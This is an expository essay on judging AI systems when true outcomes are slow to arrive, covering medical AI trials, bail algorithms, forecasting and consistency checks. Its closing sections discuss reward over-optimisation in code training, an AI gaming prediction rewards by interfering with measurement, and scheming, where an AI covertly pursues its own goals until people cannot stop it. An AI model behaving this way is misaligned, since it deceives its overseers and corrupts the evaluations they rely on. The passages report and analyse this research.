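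The gap is mostly a result of US rules. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The company doesn't have to show that patients benefit, and the older product may never have been tested for that either. When a drug wins accelerated approval based on a surrogate, its maker must at least run a confirmatory trial.

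The count covers only public evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials mainly through links in the FDA's own summaries, so they probably missed some, and they didn't check whether ordinary devices have a better record. Many of the products also perform modest tasks. If doctors already know how to use a measurement of heart chamber size, a program that produces it only needs to be accurate, so it doesn't need a survival trial.

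But even a model's accuracy can be lower outside the developer's own tests. The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that more than half of US hospitals had installed, missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis when outside researchers checked it.

### Breast screening, from detected cancers to deaths

The trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) shows how much the answer can depend on the proxy. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women there to this standard reading or to reading supported by a commercial AI program. The program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists decided which women to call back.

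We can judge the AI by the cancers that screening finds, by interval cancers or by deaths. Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Each measure is closer to what women care about than the one before, but takes longer to collect. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the detected cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers. The interval cancer counts below are calculated from the published rates.

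| Measure | With AI (53,043 women) | Standard reading (52,872 women) | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Deaths from breast cancer | Not reported | Not reported | |

The AI did very well on the first measure. Radiologists using it found 76 more cancers, with 44 per cent fewer readings and only seven more false alarms.

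Counting detected cancers can mislead because of overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. She may have surgery or radiotherapy for nothing, yet her case still counts as a success in the detection rate. The two kinds of cancer add up to 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so, apart from chance, the extra 65 correspond to cancers that women in the standard group also have but don't yet know about. Some will grow, and finding them early may save lives. The rest are overdiagnosed, and nobody knows how many of the 65 those are.

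The 65 cancers are probably a mixture of dangerous and harmless ones. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer (cancer still confined to the ducts), which often does no harm. They also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 with standard reading. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the many small, invasive tumours as a sign of benefit. But a small tumour can be either a dangerous cancer caught early or a harmless one, and 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade.

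Overdiagnosis also inflates sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found. Gommers and colleagues report a sensitivity of 80.5 per cent with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8 per cent without it (262 of 355). If the AI had found 76 extra cancers, all harmless, and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4 per cent, or 338 ÷ (338 + 93), without helping anyone.

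Interval cancers are a better proxy because finding a harmless tumour doesn't reduce their number. The result was much less dramatic than headlines such as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The ratio of 0.88 is a 12 per cent fall, but its confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The difference was 11 cancers, and two groups of this size with identical screening would typically differ by about 13 by chance.

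MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to tolerate up to 20 per cent more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18 per cent increase, just inside that limit, so the AI passed. To have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a true reduction of 12 per cent, they would have needed almost 600,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as they had.

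The dangerous kinds of interval cancer were also less common with AI than with standard reading. There were 38 tumours larger than two centimetres, against 48, and 43 of the subtypes with a poorer outlook, against 59. These differences are encouraging, but each is small enough to be due to chance, and many of the same women are counted in both categories.

MASAI's non-inferiority result still gives a country that is short of radiologists good grounds to drop many second readings without expecting to miss a larger number of dangerous cancers. Claiming that the AI saves lives would require stronger evidence.

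Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science (*'A second set of eyes'*) that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". Women with interval cancers do tend to have worse outcomes, but that association is between individual patients. The closest evidence from comparing trials concerns late-stage cancers. IARC (2024), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, reports that across past breast screening trials, effects on late-stage cancers and on deaths were closely related, but deaths fell much less than late-stage cancers did. Those trials mostly compared screening with no screening, whereas MASAI compared two ways of reading the same images. If the AI prevents some interval cancers, the fall in deaths could well be smaller than 12 per cent.

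MASAI is unlikely to show whether AI-supported screening reduces deaths from breast cancer, however long the researchers wait. If one in ten of the 355 women with cancer in the standard group died of it within ten years, that would be about 36 deaths. A 12 per cent reduction would mean about four fewer deaths, far too few to distinguish from chance. Later screenings will also make the groups harder to compare, because they will find many of the cancers that radiologists missed in the standard group.

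The results also depend on how radiologists use the program. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* discusses MASAI alongside two other prospective studies. In one, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and detection rose by 4 per cent. In the other, from Korea, a single radiologist worked with AI support, and detection rose by 13.8 per cent. The review gives a pooled figure but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

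Even within MASAI, the gain in detection rose from about 20 per cent among the first 80,000 women to 29 per cent in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the AI, though chance could also explain the difference. The radiologists also overruled the AI often, calling back only 39 per cent of the women it placed at the very highest risk. So the trial tested the combination of one program and 16 Swedish radiologists. Topol, who favours using AI for all mammograms, notes that in the United States a single radiologist reads each one, so there is no second reading to drop.

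### Polyps and colon cancer

AI for colonoscopy has been through many more randomised trials, but nearly all of them measured detection rather than patient outcomes. The program analyses the live video of the bowel and marks anything that looks like a polyp. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials, 37 of them in gastroenterology. In all but one of those 37, the main measure was how much doctors found or missed.

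In 2023 Cesare Hassan and colleagues pooled 21 trials and found that doctors using AI detected at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 44 per cent of patients, compared with 36 per cent without AI. Doctors remove the adenomas they find, so finding more should prevent cancer.

In a 2014 study of 136 American doctors, Douglas Corley and colleagues found that each extra percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate was associated with a 3 per cent lower risk of later bowel cancer among the doctor's patients. At that rate, the AI's eight extra points would mean about 22 per cent fewer cancers (0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78).

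That calculation contains the same mistake the hospital made with the blood protein. Corley compared doctors, and those who find more adenomas may also look more carefully and remove growths more completely, whereas the AI changes only what the doctor notices. Most of the extra adenomas in Hassan's trials were small, the number of advanced ones hardly changed, and doctors also removed more polyps that could never have become cancer.

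The trials didn't follow patients long enough to count cancers, so researchers have had to simulate the effect. In 2025 Halvorsen and colleagues estimated that over ten years AI would prevent 11 cancers and 2 deaths for every 10,000 people screened, while roughly 600 more people would need repeat colonoscopies for monitoring. A guideline panel for the *BMJ* weighed such estimates that year and made a weak recommendation against routine use. The simulation depends on how many small adenomas would have grown, which nobody knows precisely, so the benefit could be larger or close to zero.

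AI may erode doctors' skills, a harm that these trials can't detect. In a Polish study from 2025, doctors' adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28 to 22 per cent after their four centres introduced it. The patients may also have changed, so AI may not be the cause. But if doctors do lose skill, a later trial at such a centre would overstate the AI's benefit, because the doctors working without it would be worse than they were before it was introduced.

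### An alert that researchers tested on deaths

In a trial published in 2024, Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues in Taiwan measured the true outcome directly. They tested an AI that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The trial covered 15,965 patients at two hospitals. Doctors in one group received an alert when the estimated risk was high, while those in the other gave their usual care.

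Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of patients in the alert group had died, against 4.3 per cent of the others (hazard ratio 0.83, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk tracings, who received more intensive care and had a death rate about 31 per cent lower with alerts than without. Among these high-risk patients, 0.2 per cent died from heart disease with alerts and 2.4 per cent without, but this difference rests on very few deaths and seems too large to be typical.

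One trial whose confidence interval almost reaches 1 isn't conclusive, and other hospitals may respond to alerts differently. Still, the trial is better evidence of benefit than a large gain in accuracy would be. Nobody can say exactly what the AI recognises in a tracing, and the alert comes with no instructions for the doctor, but neither gap matters much for judging the policy because the researchers counted deaths. Counting deaths was practical because about 4 per cent of these patients died within three months. By comparison, fewer than 0.2 per cent of women in MASAI had an interval cancer within two years.

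Few other trials of AI in heart disease tested whether it improved patients' health. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Johnson and Leeson) found 31 randomised trials in a search up to April 2026, with almost 1.7 million patients. The AI significantly improved the main measure in 22 of them, but that measure was usually an intermediate step in care. About two-thirds of the trials followed patients for less than a year, and only seven had a low risk of bias.

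In pooled results from some of the trials, AI that helped doctors interpret images reduced heart attacks and other major events by 26 per cent (interval 4 to 42 per cent). Pooled results for AI applied to ECGs showed no clear effect on how often doctors detected heart failure (ratio 1.22, interval 0.70 to 2.14). Ong and colleagues rate the certainty of all the pooled evidence as low or very low.

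Mobile health apps that use AI lowered systolic blood pressure by 3.2 mm Hg. Blood pressure is a well-validated proxy, and drug trials suggest that a lasting fall of this size should reduce major cardiovascular events by about 7 per cent. This estimate assumes that lowering blood pressure with an app has the same benefit as lowering it with drugs, which is reasonable if the app works by getting people to take their tablets. There is no comparable way to estimate patient outcomes from most of the other measures in these trials, such as how often doctors order a heart scan.

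### Correct diagnoses in simulated patients

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which the company describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time, while the physicians were right 36 per cent of the time, though they could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

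This is an earlier step than counting the cancers found in MASAI, because it involved no real patients and tested only whether the AI could reach a diagnosis that was already known. The evidence for that ability is strong. The AI is scored against the case's final diagnosis rather than on agreement with the physicians, so an AI that is better than they are can score higher.

A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes the treatment and the new treatment works. On the hard cases, the AI would correctly diagnose 47 more patients in every hundred. Suppose half of them have a disease that doctors can treat, and in half of those cases the doctors would have made the diagnosis in time anyway. About 12 patients in a hundred would then benefit, minus any harmed by a wrong diagnosis or an unnecessary test. Even a fraction of that would be a large gain, but the study didn't measure how many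 patients benefited.

Hospitals could measure fairly quickly whether the system helps patients. They could randomly assign emergency patients to doctors with or without it and count deaths and readmissions over 90 days, much as the Taiwanese researchers did with their alerts.

### When an AI reads the endpoint

So far, researchers have judged medical AI mostly by measurements that people or laboratories made, but AI is starting to make such measurements too. Drug trials for MASH, a disease in which fat and inflammation scar the liver, rely on pathologists to score biopsies, and pathologists often disagree. In 2025 the FDA accepted an AI tool, AIM-MASH, for scoring these biopsies in trials, with a pathologist responsible for the final reading.

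The biopsy score was already a proxy for liver failure and death. Using an AI to read the biopsy adds another source of error, because the AI's score may differ from a perfect reading. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, consider this the safer use of AI, since the tool only automates a measurement that researchers already accept. An accurate tool may also be more consistent than a tired pathologist.

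Using an AI to compare treated and untreated patients becomes unsafe if the treatment affects the AI's errors, just as an AI judge misleads when it is less accurate on one version of a chatbot than on the other. Suppose a drug only changes how the tissue looks under the microscope, and 20 of every 100 patients improve with or without it. The AI detects 90 per cent of real improvements in both groups. Among patients who did not improve, it wrongly reports improvement in 10 per cent of the untreated and 25 per cent of the treated. For every 100 patients in each group, it then reports 38 improvements with the drug (18 + 20) and 26 without it (18 + 8), so the drug appears to raise the improvement rate by 12 percentage points when it has no effect on that rate.

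The danger is greater if an AI also chooses the treatments, because it will tend to pick drugs that the AI reading the biopsies overrates. If developers trained both systems on the same slides, the two may share the same mistakes, and a good score from the reader would then be weak evidence for the choice. Pathologists could catch some of these errors by reading a random sample of biopsies from both groups without knowing who had the drug. They would still miss any change in the tissue that misleads them as well as the AI.

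A more ambitious use is to let an AI predict the long-run outcome and treat its prediction as the endpoint. Dean and colleagues study a version of this that needs no comparison group:

1. Train an AI on untreated patients to predict, for example, heart failure from an ECG.
2. Take an ECG from each treated patient before and after the treatment.
3. Predict the patient's risk at the same future date from each tracing.
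4. Average the differences between the two predictions, and take the result as the treatment's effect.

This requires Prentice's main criterion to hold, with the second ECG as the surrogate. The treatment's whole effect has to show in that ECG, and the AI has to have learned the relevant pattern from people who never had the treatment.

A simulation shows that an AI's accuracy in predicting outcomes can be a poor guide to how well it estimates a treatment's effect. Two hidden factors determined each patient's outcome, and the treatment changed only one of them. One AI received a noisy measurement of that factor and an exact measurement of the other, while a second AI received the reverse. Both predicted outcomes equally well, with an R² of 0.51. The treatment's true effect works out to about 0.66 on the simulation's scale. The first AI underestimated it by 0.53, and the second was off by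 only 0.01.

Dean and colleagues found a similar pattern in real patients. They trained an AI to predict heart failure from ECGs and applied it to women with breast cancer who had taken one of two drugs that can damage the heart. The AI's estimates came closer to the observed effect for anthracyclines, which damage the heart's structure, than for trastuzumab, which blocks a signal that heart cells use. This is probably because the ECG reflects structural damage better. The comparison is imperfect because the observed effects came from adjusted hospital records rather than a randomised trial, and only 195 women had taken trastuzumab.

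The remedy is to follow some of the treated patients to the true outcome and use the AI's errors to correct its estimate:

corrected effect = average change in the AI's prediction + average error in treated patients − average error in untreated patients

An error here is the true outcome minus the prediction. Suppose the AI predicts that a drug lowers the risk of heart failure from 20 to 14 per cent, a change of −6 points. Among the treated patients whom researchers follow, 17 per cent develop heart failure, so the AI's error for treated patients is +3 points. If its predictions for untreated patients are right on average, the corrected effect is −6 + 3 − 0, or −3 points, which is half the reduction the AI predicted.

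The correction can make even a poor AI surrogate useful. In the simulation with the AI that missed most of the effect, researchers knew the true outcome for 10 per cent of the patients. Adding the AI's predictions for the rest narrowed the confidence interval by about 29 per cent, roughly as much as following twice as many patients would have. The method lets researchers follow fewer patients, but for an outcome such as ten-year survival, they still can't calculate the first correction until some treated patients have reached the ten-year mark.

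## What can be checked before any outcome arrives?

The hospital already has ten-year survival data for patients its doctors treated more than ten years ago. The AI had no part in their care, but the doctors sometimes chose what the AI would have chosen. Statisticians can use those cases to estimate how patients would have done under the AI's policy, a method called off-policy evaluation. This method uses survival itself, so the hospital doesn't have to trust a proxy.

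### Replaying the AI's choices on old records

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 old patient records, and the AI would give drug A to severe cases and drug B to mild ones. The obvious way to check the AI's choices is to look up how patients fared when their doctors chose the same drug the AI would have.

| Patients | Number | AI's choice | Received that drug | Survived, of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
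| Severe | 400 | A | 100 | 60 |
| Mild | 600 | B | 480 | 432 |

Of the 580 patients whose treatment matched, 492 survived, or 85 per cent. This flatters the AI, because the doctors agreed with it much more often on mild cases. Reweighting corrects for that by counting each matching record more heavily the less likely the doctors were to make that choice. They gave drug A to a quarter of severe patients, so each of those 100 records counts four times. They gave drug B to 80 per cent of mild patients, so each of those counts 1.25 times:

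estimated survival = (60 × 4 + 432 × 1.25) ÷ 1,000 = 78 per cent

The answer is right only if the records contain everything that affected both the doctors' choice and survival. If the doctors withheld drug A from severe patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded the frailty, the 100 who received it were stronger than the 300 who didn't, and 78 per cent is too high. Records from a randomised trial avoid this problem.

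The doctors must also have made the AI's choice reasonably often. That is a mild requirement for one decision but a severe one for a long course of treatment, because the weight of a record is a product over all the steps:

weight = product over steps of (AI's probability of the action ÷ doctors' probability of the action)

If the AI always picks a single action, one mismatch at any step reduces a record's weight to zero. The table shows how many of 100,000 records would match the AI at all ten steps, assuming the same chance of agreement at each step.

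| Agreement at each step | Records that match throughout |
|---|---|
| 90% | 34,868 |
| 70% | 2,825 |
| 50% | 98 |
| 30% | 0.6 |

At 30 per cent agreement, the hospital should expect to find one matching record or none. If it finds one, that record has a weight of about 169,000, and the estimate depends on whether that patient lived. Collecting 1,000 matches would take about 170 million records. The method therefore works best for policies that hardly differ from what doctors already do, but an AI that is much better than the doctors will probably differ from them a lot.

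Analysts can fill the gaps with a model of how patients respond to treatment, and can combine the model with reweighting so that each partly corrects the other's errors. But where doctors never made the AI's choice, there are no cases to reweight, and the model's prediction is a guess based on patients who received other treatments.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical use of this method was for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Doctors support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but they disagree about doses. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski, Aldo Faisal and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which learned to choose doses from about 17,000 intensive-care stays. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and doses into 25 combinations,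 and rewarded the algorithm when a patient survived for 90 days.

The researchers then evaluated the policy on reweighted records from about 79,000 stays at other hospitals, and estimated that it was better than the doctors' own. Deaths were also lowest among patients whose doctors had given roughly the doses the AI recommended, which on average meant less fluid and more vasopressor.

Critics soon questioned both findings. Omer Gottesman and colleagues warned that the number of patients whose treatment matches the AI's advice shrinks exponentially with the number of decisions. In a three-day stay with 18 steps, if treatment matched at 80 per cent of steps, fewer than 2 per cent of the records would match throughout. They also pointed out that a policy of never giving drugs can look good when analysts compare deaths by how closely doses matched the policy, because patients who need no drugs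 are the most likely to survive. In 2019 Russell Jeter and colleagues examined the AI's advice for individual patients and found some that seemed clinically doubtful.

In a later experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses for written cases, and seeing the AI Clinician's suggestions changed what they prescribed. That influence helps patients only if the AI's doses are better than those the doctors would otherwise choose. Eight years after the 2018 paper, there appears to be no randomised trial showing whether patients live longer when doctors follow the AI Clinician. The 2018 result was a good reason to run such a trial, because deaths from sepsis come quickly enough to count within three months.

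### Outcomes that nobody could record

Sometimes a past decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome that would test it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of predicting whether a suspect will commit another crime, which nobody can check if the suspect is in jail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because earlier decision-makers selected which cases have a known outcome.

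Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues dealt with missing outcomes in a 2018 study of bail in New York City, where judges had to decide whether a defendant was likely to miss a court date if released. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this from about 758,000 cases, but the records included outcomes only for released defendants. A jailed defendant could be riskier than a released one with the same file, because the judge might have acted on something the records omitted, such as behaviour in the courtroom.

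Their solution relied on the fact that some judges were more lenient than others, although chance largely decided which judge heard a case. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss their court date, and strict judges release 80, of whom 14 do. The comparison then goes as follows:

1. Start with the 90 people the lenient judges released, whose behaviour is known.
2. Let the algorithm choose the 10 riskiest of them to jail instead.
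3. Count how many of the remaining 80 missed their court date.
4. Compare that number with the strict judges' 14.

If eight of the ten people the algorithm picked for jail had missed their court date, then ten of the remaining 80 did, so the algorithm would have done better than the strict judges while jailing the same number of people. This comparison uses only real outcomes. In the actual data, the algorithm chose which extra defendants to jail considerably better than the strict judges did.

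The comparison can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail. In the study's best-known estimates, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. Those estimates need outcomes for jailed defendants, which the researchers estimated from released defendants with similar records. The results are plausible, but they assume that the two groups would behave alike if released, an assumption the stricter comparison avoids.

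A hospital has the same gap in its records if its doctors never gave a strong drug to frail patients. Among patients who received the drug, the hospital can check whether the AI would withhold it from the right ones. But the AI may recommend the drug for frail patients, and the hospital has no record of how they respond to it.

### A record on questions that resolve quickly

People can also give an AI new questions whose answers arrive soon and score its answers. Forecasting tournaments do this on a large scale. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI bots with ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero means a tie.

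| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the result doesn't establish that the two teams are equal. The bots have clearly improved since 2025, however. The bot team consisted of the top ten bots, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Human professionals still took the top four individual places.

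Another long-running comparison supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who forecast earlier questions exceptionally well, but its human forecasts date from 2024.

A forecasting record is strong evidence about questions like those in the tournament. Nobody can have tuned the AI to answers that didn't exist yet, and no human has to judge its reasoning. But the questions resolve within months. A typical one from the spring was how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that short-term questions limit the conclusions anyone can draw. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but the objection is sound.

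Small errors that hardly affect a short-range score can become large over a decade. Suppose an event has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any quarter, and an AI puts the chance at 1 per cent. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. On a three-month question, the AI's error adds only 0.0004 to its expected score, which would take an enormous number of questions to detect. Over 40 quarters, the true chance that the event happens at least once is 70 per cent, while the AI's quarterly figure implies 33 per cent. On a question covering the whole decade, the error adds 0.14 to the expected score, about 350 times as much.

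There is a little evidence on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. In 2023 Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on topics where the specialists had no short-range advantage. A good short-range record therefore seems to give some reason to trust long-range forecasts, but this depends on the subject, and the evidence comes from human experts rather than AI.

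The hospital could have its AI predict which patients will return within 30 days, and would soon know whether to rely on those predictions. Choosing treatments is a different skill, because the AI has to predict how a patient's result would differ under each treatment, and only one of those results ever occurs.

### Consistency checks

Some errors can be found before any outcome arrives, because the AI's answers contradict each other. If an AI gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two answers is wrong, though we can't tell which. Fluri and colleagues turned this into a general test. They choose questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then search for cases where the AI's answers break that relation.

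Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human, so no person can reliably judge whether its evaluation of a difficult position is correct. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. The researchers did this to 200,000 such positions. On Leela's scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), the evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of them and by more than 0.75 in 0.02 per cent, or about 40 positions. In another case, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a move, but after that move its estimate fell to zero.

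Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering cut these failures only by a factor of three to seven. An AI that is superhuman on average can therefore still make blunders that a beginner can recognise. A search designed to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many as random testing did.

The language models of 2023 did much worse. GPT-4 forecast sporting records that got worse in later years, which is impossible for a record. GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's history.

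Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one, because a contradiction proves that there is an error, but wrong answers can still be consistent with each other. For example, a chess program that called every position a draw would pass all the tests that Fluri and colleagues gave Leela.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) state in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a passed check counts only if the check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI responds. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and an organiser checks entries at random. If at least one entry in twenty were wrong, each check would have at least a 5 per cent chance of finding an error, and 59 checks in a row would all pass less than 5 per cent of the time. After 59 passes, the organiser can therefore rule out an error rate that high with 95 per cent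 confidence, without understanding how the AI made the schedule. But nobody knows the chance that a consistency check will expose a mistaken belief about a drug. If the belief is wrong in the same way for everyone, the chance may be zero, in which case passing any number of checks gives no evidence that the belief is correct.

Consistency could still be a useful proxy if more consistent forecasters turned out to be more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this. They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the AI. If it gives both main US parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the presidency, a trader can sell it a one-dollar bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out no more than a dollar. For a question with probability p and its opposite with probability q,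 their exact measure, which assumes a particular kind of betting market, is:

inconsistency = −2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This measure is zero if p and q add up to 1. It is about 0.01 for 50 and 60 per cent, and about 0.06 for 89 and 1 per cent, although both sums are ten points away from 100 per cent. The measure is stricter near certainty, where a small error in a probability can be costly to a bettor.

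Paleka and colleagues ran ten kinds of consistency check on forecasters built from the language models of the time and compared the results with Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. For some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, while others gave little information.

The researchers then built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks used to adjust it but not on other checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Similarly, tumour clearance in breast cancer predicts how individual patients fare but is a poor guide to which treatment is better. A developer who trains an AI to be consistent can therefore no longer use its consistency as evidence of its accuracy.

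Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which will show whether the correlation holds over several years. For the hospital, such checks are most useful for rejection. If the AI changes a patient's treatment when the same test results are listed in a different order, the doctors have found a fault on the first day.

### Rewards that reality settles

An AI that learns from human approval may learn to be persuasive. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, propose rewarding it for predictions that later events confirm. The training would work like this:

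1. The AI breaks its reasoning into claims, each with a probability.
2. A separate model estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and the AI receives an immediate reward based on that estimate.
3. Some claims are later settled by an experiment, a program run or an event.
4. The settled results correct the model that gives the rewards, and also reward or penalise the AI for the probabilities it stated.

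The scoring rule has to be "proper", meaning the AI gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds. The Brier score is proper.

Reddy M and Karmakar tested the central idea on computer code, where anyone can settle a claim in seconds by running the program. They trained a small language model to write programs, using four sources of reward. In three of them, a simple reward model scored the code from its surface features without running it. Each row shows the average at the end of training.

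| Source of the reward | Reward the AI received | Score when the code ran |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, never updated | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Reward model, updated with an AI judge's opinions | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Reward model, updated with test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Running every program | 0.460 | 0.460 |

With the fixed reward model, the real score first rose to 0.617 and then collapsed, a severe case of over-optimisation. Running only 10 per cent of the programs and updating the reward model every 25 training steps kept most of the performance achieved by running all of them. Updating with another AI's judgements helped less, because that AI's errors went into the reward model. Each source had only one training run, so the exact gaps could change, but the difference between 0.063 and 0.397 is large.

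The updates repaired the rewards, but the errors on settled claims did not show when repairs were needed. Reddy M and Karmakar had expected these errors to warn developers when the AI was exploiting the reward model. Their target, set in advance, was a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between the errors and the amount of exploitation, but the result was 0.06.

A simple correction can also make some of an AI judge's errors worse. In another test, a judge's scores were rescaled to match real results on average. Rescaling can't change which program ranks first. Because the judge had been too harsh overall, rescaling also raised the scores of bad programs that it already overrated. For the most overrated programs, the average gap between score and real result grew from 0.52 to 0.76.

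An AI rewarded for accurate predictions could make only easy claims, interfere with the measurement, or act to make events more predictable. Reddy M and Karmakar list these failure modes themselves, which weakens their claim that reality can't be gamed, "only predicted". For example, a hospital AI rewarded for accurate survival forecasts might choose a treatment with a predictably poor result over one with a good but uncertain result. They propose scoring only predictions about events the AI doesn't influence, but that would exclude the effects of its treatment choices, which the hospital most wants to know about.

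Delay is the other obstacle. Researchers in the code experiment could correct their reward model every few minutes, but the hospital would wait ten years for each batch of survival results. Until then, its reward model is a surrogate index learned from past patients. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest training a model on documents written before some date and checking its claims against what happened afterwards. The model can then practise making long-range claims without the wait, but developers must be sure that no later information has leaked into the training data, and they can check only claims about things that people tried.

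### When AI does the safety research

The hospital will eventually learn how long its patients lived, but some AI safety research concerns an outcome that has never occurred and that researchers hope to prevent. Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Its most serious concern is scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues a goal of its own, perhaps waiting until people can no longer stop it.

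A leading plan is to have AI systems do more and more alignment research, with each generation helping to show that the next one is safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this plan could fail even if none of the AI systems is scheming. They worry that the research could contain errors that nobody notices, leading people to release a dangerous system while confident that it is safe.

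Researchers can't give a powerful AI a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, readings of the AI's internal activity, and experiments on weaker systems with deliberately planted flaws. Somebody must then judge what the results imply about the next system, and Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. In drug research, the equivalent judgement rests on trials that measured both the proxy and the true outcome, but no such trials exist for a catastrophe.

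Combining the evidence is also hard, because studies that look independent may share an assumption. Suppose we initially think a new AI is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten studies then give reassuring results, each twice as likely if the AI is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds in favour of safety are 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to 0.1 per cent. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten rely on the same false theory of how AI systems behave and would have looked reassuring whether or not the AI was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9 per cent, even though every result was reported correctly.

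Human researchers also make mistakes and share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors would be harder to find in research done by AI:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that people don't expect. One might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the AI under examination that it is being tested.
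- Copies of one model share the same training and therefore the same blind spots.
- The volume of work may be too great for people to review carefully.
- Some arguments may use concepts that no human can follow.

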